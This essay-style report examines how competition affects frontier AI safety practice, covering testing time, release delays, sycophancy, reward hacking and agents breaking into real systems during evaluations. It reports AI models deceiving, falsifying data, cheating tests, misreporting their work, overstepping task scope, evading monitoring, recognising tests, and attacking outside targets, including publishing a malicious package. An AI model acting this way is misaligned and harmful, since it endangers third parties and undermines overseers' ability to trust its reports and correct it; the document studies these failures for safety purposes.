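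Anthropic had also expected more help from governments. Some of the strictest safeguards in the old policy may be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which reported that security that could stop the most skilled state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

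Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Frontier Voices. Chris Painter of the evaluation group METR called the change a move into "triage mode" and warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger grows without any single moment that raises the alarm.

One careful team made little difference in the five-team calculation, which supports Anthropic's reasoning. But that reasoning depends on several close rivals carrying on regardless, and Anthropic admitted that this situation had "not yet arisen". It gave up the promise before anyone could see what would happen if it paused. Other companies can use the same argument, because each may believe it is more responsible than the rest and that the world would be less safe if it fell behind.

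Anthropic's own account also contains some evidence that one company's promises can influence others. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and some companies later added similar filters against biological weapons. The old policy also pushed Anthropic's staff to develop better filters for its own models. But these safeguards were affordable, so their spread doesn't show that rivals would have copied a long and expensive pause.

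Anthropic replaced the old promise with three commitments that depend on its rivals. The commitments mainly concern "highly capable" models. Anthropic intends this category to match its threshold for models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and clearly no rival will soon have one | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
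| All rivals with such models can make strong safety arguments | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay if necessary |
| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

None of these commitments requires Anthropic to delay when a close rival has weak safeguards, the situation in which the race model predicts the most danger. Anthropic also warns that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

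These commitments still have some value. If several companies made the second commitment and could check one another's safeguards, each could be careful without fearing that the others would take advantage. But nothing would require any company to go first. OpenAI starts with strict requirements and may loosen them when a rival is careless, while Anthropic starts with weaker promises and tightens them when its rivals are careful. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and it kept an appendix of commitments related to competitors in version 3.4, which took effect in July.

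### A six-week delay

Anthropic used that freedom in November, when it postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to gain time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards. This was an expensive choice for a company that had just sold shares to the public, and its employees, as shareholders, stood to lose from it.

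Anthropic had previously doubted the value of acting alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes its statement that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" but would not bring about the wider discussion that was needed. The delay shows that competition does not fully determine a company's actions, but it doesn't contradict the race model. When teams know one another's abilities, the leader can use its lead to work on safety, and a company a few months ahead could lose six weeks and still be in front.

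A slowdown that applied to everyone would also help the leading company keep its place, and Anthropic may well have been the leader. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wrote in September that Anthropic was winning the race and asked whether AI companies should be allowed to regulate themselves at all. If a company that was slightly behind delayed its next model by six weeks, that would be more surprising and better evidence of voluntary restraint.

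Anthropic's rivals have sent mixed signals about slowing down. The day before Amodei announced the delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a large gain in its Gemini models' abilities, according to Constantin. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. But Pachocki also thought the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models was the need to build defences, as Kahn reports. A company can make that argument for as long as it expects its rivals' models to keep improving.

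## How release dates affect safety testing

Safety testing comes late in a model's development, so delays at any earlier stage tend to shorten it. If training takes two weeks longer than planned and the company keeps its launch date, the testers lose two weeks. Press reports from 2024 and 2025 describe testing at OpenAI shrinking from months to days. In 2026 the company delayed one leading model and cancelled another over safety concerns, yet an outside group had only three days to test the delayed model for deception.

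### From six months to a few days

OpenAI had about six months to test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o in about a week. Employees told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

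By April 2025, some testers had only days to evaluate OpenAI's o3 model, according to the Financial Times, which cited eight people familiar with the company's testing. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities came to light only after two months of testing.

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and that it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This has some merit, because its staff had to invent many tests in 2022 that they could rerun in 2025. GPT-4's six months also included repairs, since OpenAI said at the time that it spent them making the model safer and better aligned. The fall in testing time was therefore probably smaller than the headline figures suggest, but still large.

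The Financial Times also reported a complaint that OpenAI had tested earlier versions of some models rather than the ones it released. OpenAI replied that the versions were basically identical. Testing the final version is hard when time is short, because engineers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before launch, while a trial with biologists can take weeks. The company must either freeze the model and wait or test an unfinished version. Late adjustments can noticeably change a model's behaviour. That same month, OpenAI withdrew an update because it had made GPT-4o too flattering.

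Most of these accounts come from unnamed people, but OpenAI disputed the claim of harm more than the claim that time was short. The testers knew what they wanted to do but couldn't do it before the release date, which someone else had set.

### What a short test misses

Testers are less likely to miss a fault when they have more time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a fault that surfaces on average once in 60 days of testing and is equally likely to surface on any day. The chance of missing it in *t* days is then e^(−*t*/60), where e is about 2.718. The last column of the table applies if automation lets testers do ten days' work in one.

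| Length of testing | Chance of missing the fault | With tenfold automation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 95% | 61% |
| 7 days | 89% | 31% |
| 30 days | 61% | 0.7% |
| 60 days | 37% | below 0.1% |
| 180 days | 5% | below 0.1% |

Extra time helps most when testing is short. After one week of testing, two more weeks lower an engineer's chance of missing the fault from 89% to 70%. After six months, two more weeks lower it only from 5% to 4%.

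The testers would have to work about 26 times as fast to find as much in a week as in 180 days. This is plausible, because computers can run thousands of conversations with a model at once. OpenAI's reply may be right for faults that automated tests can detect.

However, an automated test can only find what somebody has worked out how to measure. Suppose the model has ten such faults, of which automated tests can detect six, while the other four need a person to notice something odd. A week of testing without automation would miss about 8.9 of the ten on average. Automation that works 30 times as fast would cut this to 3.7, nearly all of them faults that need a person. Automation that works 300 times as fast would still miss 3.6. Six months of testing without automation, by people who could find all ten, would miss only 0.5.

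The calculation also depends on the fault eventually appearing in a test. If a model misbehaves only when it concludes that it isn't being tested, testers could run the same test for years without finding the fault. They would need a more convincing test, which takes time to build.

### What testers had in 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, on September 3, 2026. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days to test a near-final version, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). On two of those days, Apollo could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

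In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. Apollo could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of tests with that of a still older model, GPT-5.5.

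The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Astra for the kind of behaviour that had led OpenAI's agents to hack Hugging Face earlier in the summer. The institute simulated difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets. Some of these were elaborate, such as inventing false identities and making useful contributions to a software project so that its developers would later accept malicious code.

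When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this happened in only 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and the institute could not tell how much this affected its actions. The institute was still running experiments to find out when OpenAI published the card, so customers got the model before the testers had finished interpreting one of their more worrying results.

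OpenAI's own version of the test had produced a cleaner result. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published two days before the launch, describes a trap based on the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into forbidden targets in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. The two tests differ in many details, so the results don't contradict each other. They suggest that a company can learn from outsiders who use a different test, even about a danger it has just studied closely.

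Apollo had days to test Astra, but OpenAI spent longer on it. By August 7, OpenAI had announced that it was slowing the release because of the model's hacking abilities, which left almost four weeks for further work. It also had reasons to release it, since Astra did better than its predecessor on most of the alignment tests and OpenAI had extended its monitoring to customers' use of the model. The card still gives little reason to think outside evaluators have much more time than they had in 2025.

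Companies now replace their models so quickly that a six-month test would hardly make sense. OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with two more models in the same month. In *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, Gangwar (2026) called this pace "breakneck speed". OpenAI then launched GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. A 180-day test of GPT-6 Astra that began on its release date would end in March 2027, more than three months after GPT-6.2 Astra came out. Longer testing therefore requires either tests that carry over from one model to the next or fewer releases.

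### Safety reports that arrive late

In 2025 some companies published safety reports only after releasing their models, or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. Google called the first release experimental and said it had tested the model beforehand. A late report doesn't prove that the testing was late, but for those three weeks users had to rely on Google's statement that it had done the testing.

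OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April 2025 with no system card. A spokesperson said the model was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). Exempting weaker models is sensible if they add no new danger. But the exemption lets the company decide which models count as frontier, and GPT-4.1 beat some of OpenAI's existing models at programming.

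The practice looks better in 2026, at least at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI published the card for GPT-6 Astra on launch day and did the same with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November. Between the two, it published the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and includes tests of jailbreaks and alignment. There are still gaps; for instance, the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover the Pro version.

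A report published on time may still be unfinished. OpenAI revised the GPT-6 Astra card several times in its first month. On September 9 it clarified how its alignment tests related to the model's training, added that an absence of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable across settings, and removed a chart it thought confusing. On September 22 it corrected some scores on a health test it had set up wrongly. OpenAI deserves credit for listing these changes publicly, but the warning about how to read the alignment results would have been most useful on September 3, when customers were deciding whether to trust the model.

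### The case for learning from real use

Supporters of iterative deployment respond to the shortage of testing time by arguing that real use will reveal failures that no laboratory test would, however long it lasted. Millions of users have purposes and habits that a test designer would never think of, and they connect the model to software the designer has never seen.

Real use involves many more tasks than testing, so it is more likely to reveal rare misbehaviour. Before launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding tool, and simulated how the new model would have handled them. An automated monitor graded misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Astra received 34 flags at level 3, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Level 3 includes deleting stored data without permission or disabling a monitoring system. Neither model received a flag at level 4, which is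 for behaviour that forms part of a broader misaligned plan.

Finding no level 4 behavior in 54,218 simulated tasks does not rule it out. If Astra did something at level 4 once in every 18,000 tasks, a sample of that size would still have about a 5% chance of containing no cases. If users then gave the model a million tasks a day, it would happen more than 50 times a day, and monitoring could reveal within hours what the simulation had missed.

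OpenAI uses past failures to design tests. It built its trap for Astra from the hardest tasks in the exercise that had led to the Hugging Face break-in, and some of its other tests use real conversations that earlier models had handled badly. Its internal use of Astra also shaped the monitoring system it gave to customers. A company that had kept all its models in the laboratory would have had fewer failures and less experience to learn from.

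A staged release can reveal some of a system's faults at lower risk. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations and later to paying subscribers, while its strongest hacking abilities stayed with a small group of trusted testers. But fewer users find faults more slowly. If 1% of the eventual users have access, a fault that would surface in a day of full release takes about 100 days to appear.

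### Robinson's objection

David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's frontier releases, thinks the company has outgrown iterative deployment. In an October 2026 essay for The Atlantic, published as he left OpenAI, he wrote that the approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" and that "the scale of those failures is growing as systems get more capable", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

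Any finite test will miss something, so a company that tested for six months would still have failures, though fewer. Total damage can still rise, however, if the damage from each failure grows faster than the number of failures falls. Suppose a company has four failures a year, each doing one unit of damage. If better safeguards halve the number of failures but a new model does ten times as much damage each time it fails, the yearly damage rises from 4 units to 20.

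Trial and error also requires that people survive the error and can correct it. Robinson's essay cites Paul Christiano, who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September, as warning that rapidly growing AI abilities carry a serious risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future. *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account of the essay by 华尔街见闻, reports that OpenAI strengthened its defences after the Hugging Face incident, but they soon failed again. A monitoring system raised the alarm about a model in training but did not shut it down, and someone stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later.

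This example suggests that the objection applies to more than release dates. A model in training has no customers, so delaying its launch would not have shortened those two and a half hours.

Robinson wants frontier AI companies to operate more like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he writes, he never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying safely or preventing a reactor meltdown. Before companies build much stronger systems, he also wants them to develop the science needed to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching.

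The comparison with aviation is useful, but it supports a more modest conclusion than the one quoted in The Express Tribune's headline, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). Aviation has learned a great deal from crashes. That way of learning is tolerable because manufacturers must show a new aircraft to be safe before it carries passengers, and independent investigators examine the accidents. AI companies could adopt both practices and still learn from real use.

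Robinson's demand for new science is harder to meet. Nobody knows how long it would take to ensure that a model behaves well when unobserved, or what evidence would show that it does, so a company that accepted this condition might have to stop for years while its rivals continued. Robinson believes that the pressure for safety has to come from outside the companies, and such pressure would at least apply to the rivals too.

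OpenAI responded that it continues to improve its safety measures. This doesn't answer the objection, because improving safeguards after each failure is what Robinson describes. OpenAI had given a better answer a month earlier, when it wrote in its statement about Astra that AI development now required "a willingness to slow down" when protections were not sufficient. Whether that is true in practice depends on what the company does when a model is nearly ready to sell.

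### What OpenAI has held back

OpenAI has delayed releases on safety grounds several times. In July 2025 it indefinitely postponed a model whose weights anyone would be able to download, then released it less than a month later. Announcing the delay, Altman wrote that the company needed time for more safety tests and that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back" (quoted in The Hans India, *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*). Iterative deployment is weakest for this kind of model because the developer can't withdraw it if problems appear after release.

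The delays in 2026 were larger. The table combines OpenAI's statements with press reports of what its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told journalists.

| What OpenAI held back | For how long | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| Certain frontier training, including some for Astra | Two weeks after the Hugging Face incident | To isolate and monitor its training systems better |
| Larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra | Longer, with a large run restarting on August 28 | To set stricter safety and security requirements for training |
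| Parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release | Several weeks, ending on September 3 | To strengthen and test protections against hacking |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled on September 28 | Deception, and actions beyond what users had asked for |

The summer pause did not halt all AI development. After two weeks, OpenAI resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls, though some small experimental runs were still on hold in September. How long the pause delayed Astra is not known exactly, because OpenAI had not announced a release date. The model came out 27 days after Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the slowdown and suggested that it might be the first time a frontier company had slowed a release over a model's hacking abilities.

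In mid-August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some work, although its closest competitor, Anthropic, had not slowed down. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. By the end of November, however, Anthropic was holding back and OpenAI had just launched GPT-6.2.

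### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

The strongest evidence against Robinson's argument is that on September 28, less than a week before his essay, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and went beyond its assigned tasks without asking for further directions. *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior* (Cross, 2026) adds that the model failed to report accurately what it had done.

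These faults affected a central feature of the product. Gangwar notes that OpenAI expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. A person who leaves a model alone for a day depends on its account of what it did. Selling the model could have been bad for business as well as dangerous. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science in London, thought it peculiar that people were even debating the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

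The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will cancel a launch when its tests find a serious problem, but it is weaker evidence about what those tests miss. Deception that shows up in a few weeks of internal testing must be fairly common. Testers would probably not have seen a fault that surfaces once in 60 days, so it probably would not have stopped the release.

Cancelling the model may also have set OpenAI back less than it once would have. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critical reading of the GPT-6 Astra card, states that GPT-6.1 already existed at the time of writing and could be trained largely within a week. A company that can train a new version that quickly loses far less by discarding one than a company that needs months. OpenAI continued the series after the cancellation, publishing the card for GPT-6.1 Terra four weeks later and releasing GPT-6.2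 Astra after 50 days. The GPT-6.2 Astra release came two and a half to seven weeks later than the October launch would have.

It isn't clear that those weeks solved the problem. According to Mowshowitz's commentary on the new system card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Inaccurate reporting was one of the reasons OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1. The new model also showed more signs of recognising tests. Mowshowitz argues that this makes the tests more misleading, so similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground.

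Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, had warned of something like this on the day after the cancellation. He said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem does not necessarily remove the problem. Barez welcomed OpenAI's decision but thought that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. He also noted that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by staying within scope and authorisation. Without that explanation, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 had missed or whether OpenAI had changed the standard.

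## How speed affects training, internal use and safeguards

A company in a hurry can cut corners when it trains a model, lets its own staff use it, or tests it for release. These decisions are harder to study than launch dates because companies seldom explain them in public. One exception is OpenAI's detailed account of what went wrong with a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter its users. OpenAI released and withdrew the update within a few days in April 2025.

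### The update that flattered people

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to rate answers, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. The weight of each signal shapes the model's behavior. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to like answers that agree with them.

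The update combined this signal with other changes, including to the model's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

For example, suppose a user describes a bad business plan, and the main signal scores an honest reply 3 points above a flattering one (the numbers here are invented). Three changes each shift the comparison by 1.2 points towards flattery. Any one of them alone leaves the honest reply 1.8 points ahead, so testing each change separately finds no problem. All three together put the flattering reply 0.6 points ahead, and training then pushes the model towards flattery.

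As well as complimenting users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

The standard checks gave little warning. The model did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions, and the small number of users in a trial seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings, which it had just trained the model to get. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

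Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off. Nobody had specifically asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's impressions. It released the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

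In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy mainly on too much attention to short-term feedback. The software developer Willison (2025) called this explanation "relatively thin" but praised OpenAI's longer account, comparing it to a good report on a service outage. In the longer account, OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and user trials looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and consider an extra trial with volunteers before some launches.

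OpenAI's account doesn't mention a deadline or a rival. The company expected the update to be fairly subtle, so it may have seen no reason to wait. OpenAI was already researching related problems such as emotional reliance, so ignorance of the literature doesn't explain the mistake, but that research had not yet become part of the launch process. OpenAI also had numbers for users' approval but not for testers' unease, which made the unease easier to overrule.

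### How training can reward cheating

Flattery is one way to get a high rating without doing the job well. Another is reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring. For example, a model asked to repair a program might write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers, leaving the program broken.

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward, whether or not the designers wanted it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on a game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end. The designers rewarded it for collecting the coin, but it learned to run to the right, and nobody could have told the difference from its score during training.

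Suppose an honest attempt at a programming task passes the tests 30% of the time, and a cheat passes 90% of the time. If reviewers catch half the cheats and mark them as failures, cheating still succeeds 45% of the time, so training favours it. Reviewers would have to catch more than two thirds of the cheats for training to favour honest attempts. If the task is broken and no honest attempt can pass, training favours even a cheat that works once in a hundred tries.

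A team judged on scores has reason to tolerate cheating by its model, even if nobody on the team wants it. If the pass rate rises from 30% to 90%, the team can report a large improvement, while checking how much of it is real takes time and can only lower the figure. There is no published case of a team knowingly allowing a model to cheat to protect its score, but the incentive is the same as for an engineer whose employer measures features and not safety.

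The best evidence that speed has damaged training comes from Anthropic. Its models learn in "environments", simulated tasks with a way of scoring the result. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and that cheats and faulty tasks appeared faster than staff could filter or fix them. Anthropic also found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. It traced the problem to faulty settings in its training software, and found other problems in code that had become messy over time.

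In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to these environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. During that time it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from cheating to broken tasks. Some flaws still remained, in some cases because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

Anthropic had already discarded three days of training on its model Mythos Preview in February, because the model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was adding excessive caveats to exploit a reward for honesty. Three days is a small delay, but a month-long freeze is a considerable one for a company with close rivals. These decisions show that a frontier company can slow its own training when it finds a problem, though not how many flawed environments it used before it checked.

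To test the effects of such flaws, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. The model became willing to tamper with its own reward and evade monitoring in order to cheat. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face break-in, a model trained to cheat this way attacked the simulated company in 38% of runs, while none of Anthropic's ordinary models did. All 80 environments were flawed, unlike those in the ordinary mix, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm a smaller share of flawed environments does.

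Repairing such a model afterwards may be harder than it looks. The Decoder reports that in an earlier Anthropic study, a model given further training on human feedback behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned when programming. A company that tested it mainly by talking to it could have thought the problem was solved.

The rule for accepting work also matters once a model is in use. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 AI agents based on six frontier models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, and still 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. If a company uses teams of agents to save time, one tolerated shortcut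 could therefore become normal practice.

### Strong models that seldom cheat

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched publicly in December 2026, suggests that the strongest models do not cheat most, so cheating may not be an unavoidable result of ability. The tracker measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one run in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

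The table adds results from Faisal and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Company | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
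| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, the difference between cheating rates of 0.8% and 1.1% is not meaningful, but the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the strongest models on sale, and OpenAI released it only seven weeks after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. So a company can release a strong model that seldom cheats, even on a fast schedule. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, which suggests that decisions about particular models matter, as well as the company's resources or competitive position.

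The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion from different tests. In its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model sometimes tried to cheat in hacking exercises, but more capable models did not try more often overall. AISI infers that cheating depends substantially on how a company trains its model.

The low figures from Gray Swan's scenarios may understate how much GPT-6.2 Astra cheats in real work, because it showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did. The tracker also doesn't measure how much extra training and review OpenAI needed to reach 0.8%. If that took an extra month, a company could still save a month by accepting more cheating. The results are evidence against a fixed trade-off between ability and honesty, but they don't rule out a trade-off between honesty and development time.

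Checking for cheating by models also takes time. AISI reads records by hand to make sure cheating has not inflated its published results. It found that models often failed to mention their cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI warns that faster releases could leave outside testers too little time to check for cheating.

### Four break-ins during tests

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, in 141,006 runs, three models had entered the systems of real organisations. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, that its first search had missed.

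In each test, the model had to find hidden text by breaking into a fictional target. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests.

| Model | What it did | Whether it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target | No, although it recognised that the company was real |
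| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed | No, it kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Yes, once it realised that the target was real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet studied in depth by September |

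In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. But in its September assessment, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and had been reckless about possible harm.

It based this partly on an experiment with the Mythos 5 record. Researchers restarted the model at various points and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

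In a later simulation of a similar test, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than in a fixed test. This time, the models were also right to believe that their surroundings were simulated.

The open connection looks more like the result of ordinary error than of haste, because two companies misunderstood each other, which can happen on any schedule. Anthropic lists several checks that could have caught the mistake, including testing the connection beforehand, watching the runs live and reading the records more thoroughly. These would have taken some time, but one rushed launch can't explain their absence, which lasted from January to July and affected four models. More likely, they were missing because a test with a made-up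 target seemed harmless. More testing under the same arrangements would have given the models more chances to attack a real target.

Speed may still have contributed indirectly. In April, Anthropic had decided that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. This expensive precaution is hard to reconcile with a company that always puts speed first. But Anthropic largely overlooked evaluations in this effort, especially those run by outside partners.

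Anthropic also links haste to two mistakes it made after the break-ins. Because it had so many records to read and wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, it relied on AI agents for its first search, and they missed the fourth case. The same hurry limited the analysis behind its July explanation, which gave too much weight to the models' stated beliefs.

### Two versions of Mythos 5

The September assessment also describes a training decision that resembles OpenAI's decision about GPT-4o. Anthropic had developed training environments to teach models to respect limits. In one kind, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these environments and another without them.

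The version of the model trained without alignment environments did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the alignment environments made the model lazy. Anthropic therefore released the version without them, which later published a malicious package.

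Anthropic now calls this a mistake "stemming from imperfect information". It no longer thinks the environments were a major cause of laziness. In a follow-up experiment, it continued training a half-trained version of Mythos 5 with a wider range of alignment environments. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, the resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic had expanded its set of environments by then, so the early ones might have helped less.

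The staff had built the environments and run the alignment tests, so neither ignorance of the literature nor hostility to safety explains this decision. But they didn't yet know whether the environments worked, and running the follow-up experiment before release could have given them better information. Anthropic doesn't say whether the schedule ruled this out. It says that it chose the version it expected users to prefer, and that it won't accept this sort of compromise in more powerful models.

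### Safeguards inside the company

Companies tie many checks and safeguards to a model's public release, and employees may have been using the model for weeks by then. If a company never releases the model, some of those checks may never happen. One of the four models in Anthropic's incidents was an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5.

A company that uses a new model in its own research sooner may get its next model sooner, so competition can affect internal use even when there is no launch to prepare for. Delaying the public release does not reduce the risk from internal use, and may prolong it if staff keep using the model in the meantime.

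Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at GovAI, warned about this problem at a briefing in Washington in late September, as Gioino (2026) reported on October 2 in *We can't trust them completely*. Chan said that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He thought that missing safeguards were "potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents", but did not name any of those incidents. He also suggested that published evaluations may not represent the conditions in which companies use their models.

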